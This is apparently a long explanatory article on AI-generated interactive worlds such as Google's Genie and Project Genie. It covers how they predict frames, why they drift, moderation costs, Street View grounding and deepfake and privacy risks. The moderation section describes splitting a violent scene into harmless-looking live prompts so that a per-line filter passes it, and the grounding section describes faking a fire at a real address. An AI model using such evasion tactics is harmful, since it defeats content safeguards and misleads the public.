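# Generated interactive worlds in entertainment, game creation and robotics, and the safety questions they raise

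## How a short prompt becomes a world that responds to its user

A generated interactive world is an environment that an AI system creates from a short text or an image and shows as moving pictures. A person or a machine can move through it and change it while the system runs. It looks like a video game, but the system computes each picture from the earlier ones and from what the user has just done, without an artist modelling the buildings or a programmer writing rules for the doors. Companies sell these systems as creative tools, game studios are trying them out, and engineers use them to train and test software agents, robots and driverless cars.

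The public could try the technique in late 2024, when the companies Decart and Etched put Oasis online, an imitation of Minecraft with no game program underneath. Within weeks Google DeepMind followed with a research model, which Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) presented in *Genie 2* mainly as a way to train agents. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that its successor ran at 24 frames a second and kept a world recognisable for a few minutes. In November 2026 Google opened the next version to outside developers (*Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026).

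### The prediction and its cycle

At the core of each system sits a world model: a learned model that predicts what will be observed next, given what has been observed and what is done. Controllable world generation means using such a model to make an environment that a user describes in a prompt and then steers while it runs. For a world that reaches its user as video, the prediction has the form

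p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ, c)

where o stands for an observation (here, one frame of video), a for an action such as a key press, and c for the prompt. The subscripts count frames and the vertical bar means "given". In words: how probable is each possible next frame, given every frame so far, every action so far and the prompt?

In practice a system cannot keep every frame, so *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model through an internal summary of the history. It does not assume that this summary equals the true state of the environment, and much of the trouble with generated worlds starts where the two differ. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "interactive" for models that accept new controls during the run. A model that receives all its actions in advance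 produces a video of them, which may still be useful for testing a robot, but nobody can change the actions partway through.

Because p is a probability distribution, the system samples each frame from many candidates. Two people who type the same prompt and press the same keys can end up in different places, so one harmless test run gives only limited evidence about the next.

Suppose a player in Genie 2 stands in front of a door and presses W, the key for "forward". The system feeds the key press and compressed versions of the preceding frames into a neural network, a transformer like those behind language models. The network predicts the next frame in compressed form by diffusion, which starts with random noise and refines it in steps into a picture. A decoder expands the result to full size, and the screen shows the door a little larger. The compressed frame then joins the history from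 which the network predicts the following frame, without consulting a floor plan.

A model learns to link the W key to forward motion during training, but ordinary video doesn't record which keys were pressed. Wu and colleagues describe one remedy that uses two networks. One compresses the change between two neighbouring frames into a small code, and the other must reproduce the later frame from the earlier frame and that code. The code can then stand in for an action. The first Genie model used this method to make videos of platform games playable. In experiments with distracting backgrounds, however, the codes captured camera movement or scenery instead of the character. Adding a small amount of video with recorded actions helped considerably.

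At 24 frames a second, the system must deliver a frame about every 42 milliseconds. A diffusion model that took fifty refining steps per frame would have less than a millisecond for each step. Developers therefore train a faster copy that needs only a few steps, a procedure called distillation. The distilled version of Genie 2 ran in real time, but with lower image quality than the original.

A high frame rate does not guarantee a quick response. Wu and colleagues measure responsiveness by the delay between an action and the first picture that reflects it. They point out that some systems decode several frames from a single prediction, so a system with a smooth display may accept commands less often than it refreshes the picture. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), gives Genie 4's delay as 0.2 to 0.5 seconds for key presses on a fast connection and one to two seconds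 for typed changes. At 24 frames per second, those delays are roughly 5 to 12 frames and 24 to 48 frames.

Guardrails, the checks and restrictions an operator uses to stop a system from producing prohibited content, are subject to the same time limit. An operator can inspect a finished film before anyone sees it, but in a live world each check must fit within the time available for a frame, add to the delay, or finish after the user has already seen the images.

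### What the user can control

The opening text or image supplies c in the formula. Genie 2 started from a single image, which the researchers usually generated from a written description. Project Genie, Google's service for making such worlds at home, has separate text fields for the environment and the character and offers a first-person or third-person view. Once the world is running, the user moves with the W, A, S and D keys, jumps with the space bar and controls the camera with the arrow keys, according to Google's *Get started with Project Genie*.

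A live prompt is a text instruction that changes a generated world while someone is in it. Genie 3 introduced live prompts as "promptable world events", and the standard examples are changing the weather and adding new objects or characters. A key press moves a character or a camera, but a live prompt can change much more, such as by putting a new person in the room. Parker-Holder and Fruchter note that the agent does not necessarily carry out the event itself. If a user types that the door swings open, for example, it opens without the agent opening it. An operator who filters only the opening prompt will therefore miss everything the user types afterwards.

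Robots and cars need another kind of input, made of numbers that specify joint angles and gripper positions for an arm or a planned path for a vehicle. Wu and colleagues explain that one summary of a whole movement is too coarse, because each frame may have to reflect a different command. IRASim, a robot simulator of this type, therefore takes in the commands frame by frame. A policy, the learned rule an agent or robot uses to choose its next action from what it observes, can then replace the human player. One run of the policy in the generated environment is called a rollout.

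### Where a locked door is kept

A player tries a locked door, walks off, and comes back a minute later. Whether the door is still locked depends on where the system stores the fact that it was locked.

A conventional game runs on a game engine, software that stores the state of the game world and applies written rules to it. If door 17 is locked, the engine keeps a record of that in memory. It checks the record whenever the player tries the handle, and the record stays the same until a rule changes it, however long the player is away. But someone has to build the door and the corridor behind it, and write down what a key does. In *ONEIRA*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly describe conventional simulators as preserving changes reliably but letting users act mostly on what the makers prepared.

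A model that predicts frames keeps no separate record that a door is locked. The only evidence of the lock is in the frames where the handle turned and the door stayed shut. Once those frames drop out of the model's limited memory, the door may open at the next push, because doors probably open in most footage of people pushing them. Early systems lost much more than the state of a door. Willison (2024) noticed that looking straight up at the sky or down at the ground in Oasis was enough to replace the surroundings with a new world, presumably because a frame filled with sky holds no information about what was below it. Genie 3 is much more consistent. Its visual memory reaches back about a minute, or some 1,440 frames, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter attribute its consistency to training, since the system stores no three-dimensional model of the place.

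Other systems, such as World Labs' Marble, turn the prompt into a fixed 3D scene and export it as a file. A door in the scene stays in the same place however long the player is away. But the door is only a shape with a surface, and it has no working lock until a developer loads the scene into a game engine and writes the code for one.

Yang and colleagues ran a test similar to the door test. In each of 50 cases, a 20-second video showed an action that changed an object, and the camera then turned away and came back. An AI judge decided whether the object had kept its new state. Three interactive world models passed in 39%, 41% and 44% of cases, while the researchers' own system, ONEIRA, passed in 80%. ONEIRA records every change in a table, draws the table's contents as coloured boxes, and uses a video model to paint the finished picture over them.

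The gap probably overstates what the table contributes. A general video model that received stored frames from earlier in the run, but no table, reached 68%, only six fewer cases out of 50. One of the weaker models, YUME 1.5, carried out only 5% of the requested actions in a separate test, so some of the changes it seemed to lose may never have happened. Even with a written record and an absence of only 20 seconds, the picture did not match the record in one case out of five.

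It is harder to make the world carry on while nobody is looking, so that a guard can come by and unlock the door. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, using 9,600 videos from 23 models. In one scene, a cat is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away. The cat should be on the bed when the camera turns back, but the models usually resumed objects in the state they were in when the camera left them. Using a larger model did not fix this. The video model Wan scored 0.66 for the state of returning objects with 1.3 billion parameters and 0.62 with 14 billion. Some of the 23 models take only a written prompt, so the result is better evidence about video models in general than about any one playable product.

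A buyer also cannot judge a model's memory by how good its frames look. In *MemoBench* (2026), the model FantasyWorld produced better-looking frames than LingBot-World but was substantially worse at bringing back objects that had left the view.

### Why drift grows with time

Drift is unwanted change in a generated world over time, such as an object that alters or vanishes while out of view. Wu and colleagues trace it to two mechanisms. The first is lost context, which occurs because the model's memory is finite and drops whatever has been out of sight for long enough. The second is feedback, which occurs because the model usually predicts from real footage during training but from its own output in use. If it draws a doorway slightly too narrow, it bases the next frame partly on that error.

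Developers have partial remedies for the errors that build up from frame to frame and for the model's failure to remember places the user has left. GameNGen, which reproduces an existing game, adds noise to the frames the model learns from, so that it learns to continue from imperfect ones. Self-Forcing trains the model to continue from its own output. WorldMem stores old frames with the time and camera position and retrieves them when the user comes back. But retrieval takes storage and computing time, and it brings back the old picture even where the world should have changed.

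In an invented example, an object has a 1% chance of changing in any one second, regardless of what happened before. At 24 frames a second, that is roughly one bad frame in 2,400. The chance that the object changes within a minute is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%, and within two minutes it is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%. If a room has ten such objects, each changing independently, the chance that at least one is lost or altered within a minute is 99.8%. To keep the risk for a single object under 5% for a minute, developers would have to bring the rate below about 0.09% a second.

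Real drift may not follow this curve, which assumes a constant rate. Drift could be faster if errors compound, and slower for an object that stays in view. The rate also seems to depend on what the user does. Google DeepMind warns that drift in *Genie 4* is more noticeable in longer runs, after several complex prompts and when the user moves around the scene. An agent that trains in such a world for long periods will encounter these errors far more often than a player does.

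Drift is easy to miss while it happens. Wu and colleagues distinguish temporal coherence, which means that neighbouring frames fit together, from world consistency, which means that some possible world could have produced all the frames. A locked oak door can become an open archway while the user is away, without any jerk or flicker on the screen. A hard cut in a film breaks temporal coherence but not world consistency.

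### Misuse, unreliability and deception

Safety questions about generated worlds come in three kinds, which call for different remedies.

Misuse occurs when a user deliberately writes prompts to produce harmful material. It mostly harms people and companies outside the session, such as a person whose likeness the user copies, a studio whose characters the user imitates, or a child who comes across the result.

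A generated world is unreliable when, without anyone intending harm, it fails to behave as the real or intended world would. This can harm people who depend on its accuracy, including bystanders who never saw it, such as a pedestrian in front of a car that passed its tests in generated traffic. Wang and colleagues describe how a small error can lead to an accident. A robot approaches an obstacle it cannot see. Its model has lost track of the obstacle's position and predicts a clear path, so the planner picks that path and the robot has too little time to stop. They distinguish such accidents from attacks, in which someone corrupts the data or inputs to cause the error. They also warn that a realistic picture can hide physical errors, which makes visual inspection unreliable.

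Deception occurs when someone mistakes a generated world, or a recording of one, for reality. It harms viewers who act on the false belief and the people the belief is about. According to Wu and colleagues, interactive generation adds to the older problem of fake video because the fabrication can respond to its viewer in real time. Making generated worlds more reliable may also make deception easier. A world in which a door stays in the same place is better for testing a robot, but that consistency also removes cues that people and detection software use to recognise generated footage.

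## Project Genie: worlds that subscribers make for themselves

Project Genie is a web tool that lets Google's paying subscribers create generated worlds. One person describes a world, explores it and is usually the only one to see it. Misuse of the tool begins with something that person types, uploads or does, and Google can intervene at several points between the prompt and the finished recording.

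### From invited testers to subscribers

When Google DeepMind presented Genie 3 on 5 August 2025, only a small group of outsiders could use it. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*, the company expected the limited release to reveal risks early. The model had other limits, including a narrow range of actions for characters and unreliable simulations with several independent agents.

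On 29 January 2026 Google put Genie 3 into Project Genie and opened the tool to adults in the United States who subscribe to AI Ultra, one of its paid plans. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) described a prototype with sessions of up to 60 seconds and no live prompts, although the model could already handle them. In May Google opened the tool to Ultra subscribers in other countries and introduced worlds that start from Street View photographs (Rivas, Herbert and Segaran, 2026, *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View*).

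Google announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026 and gave it first to trusted testers, according to ケータイ Watch's *グーグル、リアルタイムで世界を生成・操作できるAIモデル「Genie 4」発表* (2026). Ultra subscribers got it in Project Genie on 18 November, while subscribers to the AI Pro plan could join a waiting list. The next day Google added it to the Gemini API, which developers use to build Google's models into their own software.

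Outside testers therefore had Genie 3 for almost six months before any subscriber could use it, and Genie 4 for 22 days. Genie 4 gives users more ways to cause trouble because it produces speech and accepts live prompts. Google may have tested it privately for longer, and by November it had almost ten months of experience with Project Genie. Even so, three weeks is not much time for outsiders to find problems and for Google to fix them.

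### One session, from description to video

A subscriber creates a world by describing an environment and a character in separate fields. To walk a fox through a harbour town, for example, a subscriber could enter "A fishing harbour at dusk, wet cobbles" for the environment and "a fox in a yellow raincoat" for the character. Someone without an idea can click "Roll the dice" and get a surprise. At busy times, subscribers wait for a turn and then have 30 seconds to create the world, according to Google's help page for the tool.

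Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, then draws a still picture of the scene, which Google calls a sketch. Users can preview and adjust the sketch before they enter the world (McHugh-Johnson, 2026, *Create new worlds in Project Genie with these 4 tips*). They can add, change or remove elements, for example by making the yellow raincoat red. The world model starts running only when the user clicks "Next".

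The fox now stands on the quay, and the subscriber steers it with the keyboard. As of October 2026, when the tool still ran on Genie 3, a bar at the top of the screen showed how much of the 60 seconds remained. Google lists several known problems, including that the character sometimes runs backwards, some worlds get darker as they go on, and the controls lag. If the character doesn't follow the controls in a realistic scene, Google suggests making the scene more like a game.

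Until November, a subscriber who wanted rain had to ask for it before the run started, because the only controls during the run were keys for movement and the camera. Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced real-time editing for Project Genie in *Genie 4 is now available*. The subscriber can now type "a storm comes in from the sea" while the fox is on the quay, and the sky darkens a second or two later. Google also added an agent that helps build a world through conversation, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026).

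When the time is up, the subscriber can download a video of the walk, reuse the prompts or "revisit" the world. Revisiting generates a new world from the same prompts, and Google warns that the result can differ. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind opens Project Genie to US Gemini subscribers* also describes a remixing function that lets users change existing worlds. 凤凰网 reports that developers who use Genie 4 through the API cannot go back into a finished session either.

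So the place is gone after each session, and only the prompts and a recording remain. This is a minor disappointment for a player, but it also limits how Google can investigate a complaint. A moderator can watch the recording but can't return to the harbour to find out what the model would have generated behind a door the fox never opened.

### What Genie 4 adds

Genie 4 is Google's first world model to generate sound in real time. A harbour scene comes with the sounds of waves and gulls without the user asking for them. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that characters can talk to each other or react to what happens around them, and that their dialogue adapts as the scene changes.

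Google's Gemini models do the less visible work of managing events with several stages. A model that predicts frames is good at continuing what is already on the screen, but these events also require keeping track of a goal. Suppose the subscriber types "the ferry comes in, and the captain ties it up and asks the fox for a ticket". Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks this into steps, such as the ferry's arrival, the rope and the question, then monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it to keep the steps on track. If the subscriber interrupts with "the captain slips on the wet stones", Gemini revises the remaining steps.

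Google DeepMind adds that another model, Gemini Omni, grounds the world's appearance and behaviour in reality, while Gemini's reasoning helps to keep events coherent. This could reduce some of the forgetting in generated worlds. If the ferry vanished before the captain had tied it up, a planner could presumably restore it, but would first have to detect the error. According to 凤凰网, the system still generates frames from a rolling window of recent ones and builds no lasting 3D scene.

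Google DeepMind's evidence for the improvement consists of demonstrations, including a robot arm that dispenses liquid into a lab plate and sets off tiny sparks, and a magician beside an open box with a peacock in it. It gives no success rates, and Google notes at the end of the presentation that the recordings come from real interactions but have been shortened. Some of the prompts are several hundred words long. One specifies exactly two axolotls and ends with "Do not mix animal species or add legs!", which suggests that earlier attempts had mixed species or added legs.

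Google DeepMind acknowledges several limitations in Genie 4. The model often produces legible text only if the opening description contains the words, so a ferry's name may be illegible if the description leaves it out. Simulating several characters that act independently is still a research problem, as is generating accurate sound.

### One minute, two minutes or three

Published figures for the length of a Genie world range from one minute to "a few", mainly because they measure different things.

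| Length | What it measures | Model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few minutes | How long the world stays consistent | Genie 3, preview of August 2025 | Parker-Holder and Fruchter |
| 60 seconds | Length of a session in Project Genie | Genie 3, until November 2026 | Google |
| Up to 3 minutes | Length of a session in Project Genie | Genie 3, since November 2026 | overfeed.news |
| Up to 2 minutes | How long a scene stays consistent | Genie 4, launch report | Gangwar |
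| Around 1 minute | Continuous interaction | Genie 4, Google's own list of limits | Google DeepMind |

Someone who opens Genie 4 should therefore expect about a minute of interaction, which is Google's limit. The two minutes in Gangwar's report refer to how long the picture stays coherent. Google DeepMind states the limit for the model in general, on a page that already mentions the November releases, so it should apply to the API as well as to Project Genie. However, Google may not have updated that line since October.

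Gangwar also writes that two minutes is double the limit of Genie 3. That fits Genie 3's one-minute visual memory or its original session length, but not the few minutes of consistency that Google reported in 2025. A subscriber who wants to explore a world for longer is now better off with the older model.

Drift is only part of the reason sessions are so short. Each session occupies its own hardware for as long as it runs, and Google DeepMind linked the original 60-second limit to that expense, according to the Particle.news digest *Google DeepMind Rolls Out Project Genie to AI Ultra Subscribers*. The API prices reported by 凤凰网 make this plausible, since a minute of Genie 4 costs a developer about $6.05, or about $18 for three minutes. There is no free tier, and even developers on the highest of the three paid tiers can run only ten sessions at once.

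### Runway's alternative

Runway, a company known for its video generators, presented a comparable system, GWM Worlds 2, in September. According to Runway (2026), the user defines the place, subjects, visual style and physical rules of an interactive environment. The user then steers it with continuous camera movement and "text actions", which can apply to any subject or to the whole scene.

In Project Genie, the subscriber moves the fox with keys and uses text to change the world around it. In GWM Worlds 2, the user can write one sentence telling the fox to jump and another telling the captain to catch it. Controlling several characters this way is more like directing a film than playing a game. Written actions also let a moderator's text filter examine at least part of what the user intends, which key presses don't reveal. But users can write far more actions than a game has buttons, and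 whether an action such as a sword stroke is acceptable depends on its target.

The two systems are technically similar. The summary of GWM Worlds 2 in Runway's *Our Research* describes a research preview that runs at 720p and 24 frames a second, the same as Genie 4. It calls the video continuous and mentions no maximum length, but this does not mean a world can last indefinitely, since a system may keep producing frames long after it has stopped showing the harbour consistently.

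### What Google can check before the first frame

Google's first barrier is to limit Project Genie to AI Ultra subscribers who are at least 18, the same age limit that Google Labs sets for its experimental tools. This should keep most children out, and it lets Google suspend a subscriber's account if something goes wrong. But an adult who wants to make prohibited material can still subscribe.

The API weakens the barrier because players don't need an AI Ultra subscription to play a game built on Genie 4, although its developer needs a paid developer account. Unless Google imposes its own age check, the developer has to find out how old the players are.

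Google prohibits users from knowingly generating harmful, illegal or inappropriate content and refers them to its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, which also covers its other generators. Such a rule deters some people and gives Google grounds to act against others, but it doesn't block any content from being generated.

Checks on prompts and uploads can do that. Google says on the help page that it may refuse certain requests and that Project Genie has precautions to protect minors and uploaded photographs of people. It doesn't explain these precautions, which might exclude every recognisable face or only those of children and celebrities. Particle.news reports that the system blocks explicit content and recognisable brands, and that reporters saw it filter imitations of Disney. It is unclear from the digest whether the filter caught the prompt or the picture.

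Users can't easily tell when a filter has made a mistake. Google lists a policy breach, heavy traffic and an unsupported location as possible reasons for a failed generation. A subscriber whose request for a harmless harbour fails may blame the servers and try again, in which case Google never learns that its filter was wrong. Google asks people who get "blocked in unexpected ways" to send feedback, but they first have to realise that they were blocked.

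A classifier, a program that sorts content into permitted and prohibited, can also inspect the sketch before the world begins. The sketch is a single still image, and the user already has to wait for it. The image also shows details that a text filter can only infer, such as how old a character looks. Google doesn't disclose whether it checks the sketch.

When Project Genie launched in January, it had no live prompts, so these checks covered everything a user could type. Users could take the world somewhere the operator had not inspected only by moving through it. Genie 4 does not have this protection.

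### Why a harmless opening is not enough

Back in the harbour, the fox walks up to a shop window that was not in the sketch. Nobody has described the goods on display, so the model has to make them up. They will usually be fish or rope, but chance plays a part in every frame, so a harmless result in one test doesn't guarantee a harmless result the next time the same prompt is used.

Live prompts give a malicious user much better control. A user could type "the captain lies down on the quay", then "red paint spreads across the stones", then "the crowd starts to scream". A filter that checks each line separately will pass all three, although together they produce what looks like a killing. To catch this, the filter has to check each new line together with the earlier ones and what is on the screen. If each edit takes two seconds to appear, a one-minute session has room for thirty, and a program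 that uses the API can send them with no delay for typing.

Gemini's planning also makes requests harder to check, because it turns the user's one sentence into several steps, which may contain details that the user never mentioned. An operator who checks only what the user wrote will miss those details. A filter could check the plan before the world model generates any of it, if the planner in Project Genie passes its steps on as text. A Gemini model did this in a Google DeepMind robotics demonstration, where it sent its steps to Genie 4 as captions.

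Once Genie has generated the images, an operator has little else to check. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, the two leaders of the Genie project confirm that their model runs without a game engine, so a filter has no stored list of weapons to search. Software has to recognise a knife in the image, even if it is small, half hidden or drawn in a stained-glass style.

### The price of checking every frame

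If a classifier needed 100 milliseconds to judge a frame, the system could hold back each frame until it passed. Three copies of the classifier working in parallel would keep up with 24 frames a second, so the picture would stay smooth, but Genie 4's fastest response to a key would slow from 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. Google has little room for extra delay. 凤凰网 reports that control becomes noticeably jerky once the network alone adds more than 150 milliseconds, and that Google serves the model only from data centres in the United States.

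Alternatively, the system can show each frame immediately and check it at the same time. The user then sees two or three prohibited frames before the stream stops. This is tolerable if the aim is to prevent a usable video, because the system can cut those frames from the download, although it cannot cut them from the user's own screen recording. It works less well if the aim is to spare someone a shocking image. Checking only one frame a second would avoid most of the computation, but prohibited material could then stay on screen for about a second.

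Wrongful blocks are harder to avoid than delay, because a one-minute session contains 1,440 frames and any one of them can set off a false alarm. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one harmless frame in 10,000, and its errors are independent. The chance that it interrupts a harmless one-minute session is 1 − 0.9999¹⁴⁴⁰, or about 13%. For the three-minute sessions that Genie 3 now allows, the chance is 35%. To interrupt fewer than 1% of harmless one-minute sessions, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless frame in 143,000.

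This problem is worse because most users have no bad intentions. If one session in 1,000 contained prohibited material and the classifier caught all of it, 100,000 one-minute sessions would lead to 100 justified interruptions and roughly 13,400 unjustified ones.

In practice the errors would cluster, because neighbouring frames look alike. A coil of rope that resembles a snake in one frame will resemble it in the next twenty, so the same number of errors would spoil fewer sessions. An operator could also wait until the classifier has flagged twelve frames in a row. This would filter out isolated errors, but prohibited material would stay on screen for at least half a second before the operator acted, and anything shorter would be missed.

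One advantage of a live world over a finished film is that the system can change what happens next. If a classifier flags a fight on the quay as likely to turn bloody, the planner could drop the next step and let the captain walk away. After a false alarm, the user would lose one event, but the session would continue. Gemini already monitors the scene to keep its plan on track, so Google has part of what this would require. Google has not said whether Gemini also checks for prohibited content, or how many frames per second it examines.

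Google DeepMind describes safety in Genie 4 only briefly. It mentions "strict safety guardrails" that follow the same policies as its other models, internal evaluations before the preview, and the early release to trusted testers. It does not say whether the guardrails apply to every live prompt, to the frames or to the sound, though Google may well check all of them. It also publishes no rates for missed material or wrongful blocks. Without those figures, which only Google can collect on a large scale, outsiders cannot tell how well the checks work.

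### What happens after the session

Users can report a clip that offends them by opening the project, hovering over the clip, choosing "Flag output" and selecting what is wrong with it. This helps when the model produces something nobody asked for, such as a gruesome display in a shop window. It does very little against deliberate misuse, because the person who made the clip is often its only viewer and has no reason to report it. Google also offers a form for legal complaints, which outsiders can use once a video has reached them.

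The download is a better point for a check. By then Google has the complete recording and no longer has to deliver a frame every 42 milliseconds, so a classifier can analyse the whole sequence, including full sentences of speech. It could detect that the man, the red paint and the screaming belong together. A ten-second delay would hardly bother anyone. A check at this stage can't undo what the user has already seen, but it can protect people who see only the video. Google documents that every video carries SynthID, its invisible watermark, but not that it inspects videos before users download them.

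### Characters that talk

Google DeepMind says characters in Genie 4 "can speak directly with you". Users could therefore chat with the captain on the quay, which raises two concerns largely unrelated to prohibited pictures. They might grow attached to such a character, and it might influence what they believe or buy.

Google's published material and the launch reports contain no evidence that Genie 4 has done either. They include no study that looked for any, and by early December 2026 the model had been available to subscribers for less than three weeks. The demonstrations show that characters can talk, but not how this affects the listener.

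The product's current limits make it harder for users to become attached to a character. A session with Genie 4 lasts about a minute and cannot be re-entered, so the captain will not remember the fox tomorrow. 凤凰网 reports that the API doesn't accept live sound or video from the user, so a character cannot hear a hesitant voice or see a sad face. A developer could make the captain appear to remember by saving a summary of each conversation and adding it to the next opening prompt. But at about $6 a minute, half an hour a day would cost more than $5,000 a month.

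A character can influence a user in less time than the user takes to become attached to it. A captain can recommend a particular brand of boots in ten seconds, and a developer could arrange this with one line of text. The safety evaluations that Google DeepMind describes concern "harmful or malicious content". A friendly recommendation contains neither, and a filter for threats or sexual material would not catch it.

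An inexpensive experiment could settle some of this. Researchers could put one group of users in a world where the captain recommends the boots aloud and another group in the same world with the recommendation on a sign, then compare what the two groups choose in a shop. They would have to include the sign's text in the opening description, because Genie 4 might otherwise misspell it.

Speech also makes moderation slower. A classifier can judge a single picture, but it may need most of a sentence to recognise a threat, and by then the user has heard most of it. If the system writes the dialogue as text before it produces the sound, a filter could check the words first. Google hasn't disclosed whether the system works this way. The precautions on its October help page cover uploaded photographs of people and do not mention voices, because Project Genie had no sound when Google wrote them.

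## Worlds based on real places: the Street View feature

Since 19 May 2026, Project Genie users have been able to start a world from a real place. Google connected the tool to Street View, its collection of street-level photographs, which The Next Web's *Google DeepMind plugs Street View into its world model* (2026) puts at more than 280 billion images from 110 countries. So far the feature works only for places in the United States. Engineers use the term "grounding" for tying a generated world to images or data of a real place. Unlike an invented world, a grounded one can be wrong about the place it shows.

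### From a map pin to an invented street

The user taps a pin on a map, picks a place and, optionally, a style such as "Desert Sands" or "Stone Age", then describes a character. For example, someone might choose a corner with a pharmacy in Toledo, Ohio, skip the style and enter as a tourist with a backpack. Google supplies the view of the corner through Maps Imagery Grounding, a service it had previewed to developers a month earlier. Developers could name an address and get a photorealistic generated picture of it, according to Geo Week News' *Google Maps Platform Adds AI-Powered Imagery Tools with Implications for Geospatial Workflows* (2026).

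From there Genie predicts one frame after another, as it does for any other world. Rivas and colleagues say only that the starting location is based on Street View. The front of the pharmacy therefore comes from a photograph, while the street around the corner comes from what the model has learned about streets.

Even the opening view differs from the corner as it is now. According to Google's policy, Street View images are between a few months and a few years old. Before Google uses one to prompt a generative model, software also filters it, for example by removing whole bodies and vehicles. The tourist may therefore start on an empty street, in front of a pharmacy that has since closed.

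Jonathan Herbert of Google Maps told The Next Web that the impressive part is spatial continuity: a user can turn through a full circle and the model remembers what was behind them. But this only means that the world agrees with itself. If Genie puts a church opposite the pharmacy, the church will still be there when the tourist turns back, whether or not Toledo has one. (A Street View image usually covers the full circle, and Google doesn't say how much of it Genie receives.)

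Google's photographs are also training material, according to The Decoder's *Google pairs its Genie world model with Street View* (2026). The model may therefore have learned roughly what places that many people have photographed look like. Accurate results for the Golden Gate Bridge would be a poor reason to trust the tool on a side street in Toledo.

### What Google offers it for

Google suggests that users visit favourite places or change them, for instance by scuba diving around the Golden Gate Bridge. Another example uses the "B&W film" style to show the Fort Worth Stockyards in Texas as they might have looked in the 1920s, with saloons and vintage cars. Bilawal Sidhu, a former Google product manager, used the feature to race a Formula 1 car down the Las Vegas Strip and walk through the White House, for which Street View has indoor images. The Decoder noted soft textures and unstable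 geometry in the results.

The other use is practice for software agents and robots. Rivas and colleagues write that the feature can give them a virtual environment for navigating "the complexities of the real world". Jack Parker-Holder of Google DeepMind told The Next Web that robotics developers could train agents in simulations of real locations.

How much the invented part matters depends on what the developer wants to know. Practising on a hundred different versions of the Toledo corner may help a delivery robot get better at corners in general, but the developer would learn very little from those runs about whether it can find the pharmacy's loading bay. The generated worlds also contain physical errors. In one demonstration, a character ran straight through a row of cacti.

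### Where the photograph ends

In February 2026, before the Street View feature existed, a writer at Starling Lab, a Stanford and USC project on data integrity, uploaded a 1930s photograph by Dorothea Lange to Project Genie. The lab's *World Model News* (2026) describes walking towards a shack, then turning round to find a dusty, period-accurate landscape that Lange never photographed. For about thirty seconds, a casual viewer could have mistaken the scene for a real place. The writer could tell which parts were invented only by knowing the original photograph.

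Starling Lab contrasts this with SHARP, an Apple system that adds depth to a photograph. SHARP shows only what is in the picture, and the illusion breaks when the user steps well outside it. This is a limitation, but it also lets the user see where the evidence stops. Google could mark that boundary by tinting everything that was not in the starting image. This would be harder than it sounds, because Genie redraws the pharmacy in every frame and the redrawn version can also drift from the original.

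Someone who receives the downloaded video, unlike the person who made it, doesn't know about the pin, the style or the character. Without its caption, Google's Fort Worth example, a black-and-white walk past saloons and old cars, looks like archive film.

### False evidence of an event

In the Toledo example, the user adds smoke and flames to the sketch of the pharmacy, has the tourist run towards it and downloads the clip. Journalists often check footage by comparing it with Street View. This clip will pass, at least while the camera stays near the start, because the building in it came from Street View. The comparison confirms only the location, not whether there was a fire. Garbled lettering on a shop sign might still reveal that the clip was generated.

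Nobody has publicly documented such a clip from Project Genie, but ordinary AI tools have already caused this harm. After a small earthquake in north-west England in December 2025, an apparently AI-made picture of serious damage to Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster spread online. Network Rail stopped trains until staff had inspected the bridge and found it intact. When Israel struck Evin prison in Tehran in June 2025, a video of an explosion at the entrance circulated almost at once. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later concluded that it was AI-generated. The strike itself was real, which made the false footage easier to believe.

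Grounding in Street View makes this kind of forgery easier, but anyone with a photograph of the pharmacy can already make one with an ordinary video generator. A Genie user doesn't need the photograph, and gets a minute of continuous walking instead of a few seconds.

### False confidence in a layout

A generated version of a real place can mislead people even when no one intends to deceive them. For example, someone who uses a wheelchair might look at a pharmacy in the generated world, see a ramp at the side entrance and make the trip, only to find that there is no ramp. Google DeepMind's Genie 4 page correctly states that the model cannot simulate real places "with perfect accuracy", but it doesn't indicate how large the errors are.

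Google is unusually well placed to measure how closely these worlds match the real places. It could start a world at one Street View position, move the character twenty metres down the street, and compare the generated view with the Street View photograph from that spot. Repeating this at a few thousand addresses would show how quickly accuracy falls with distance, and whether it is higher for famous places than for side streets. Google has published no such figures.

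For Project Genie, this harm is only a concern. The closest case from ordinary AI video involved an attraction that did not exist. In 2025 Malaysian media reported, from a hotel worker's account, that an elderly couple had travelled to Perak state to ride a cable car they had seen in a video. Both the cable car and the presenter who praised it were AI-generated. A wrongly shown ramp would be a smaller error, but much harder to notice before travelling.

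### Intrusion on the people who live there

Google blurs faces and number plates in Street View, and extra filtering removes bodies and vehicles before an image can be used to generate a world. These measures protect passers-by more than residents. The home of a family living above a pharmacy, for example, is still recognisable from its address and front.

The family can ask Google to blur the whole house. Google then excludes the newly blurred image from later AI prompting, but the request doesn't affect AI images that already exist or that other people have published. The family therefore has to know about the feature and request the blur before someone else generates an image of the house.

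Street View already shows the outside of the house, and Genie invents the interior, so exploring the generated version would not help a burglar. Genie does add to the intrusion by letting a stranger simulate events at the address. A neighbour with a grudge could generate a clip of the house on fire and send it to the family. Google's policy prohibits using Street View to harass people, but the family would have to trace the clip to Google before they could use the policy.

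This is also a concern with no publicly known case. The nearest precedent involves ordinary Street View. A couple near Pittsburgh sued Google in 2008 after its car photographed their house from a private drive, and the case ended two years later with a payment of one dollar.

### How well people recognise AI video

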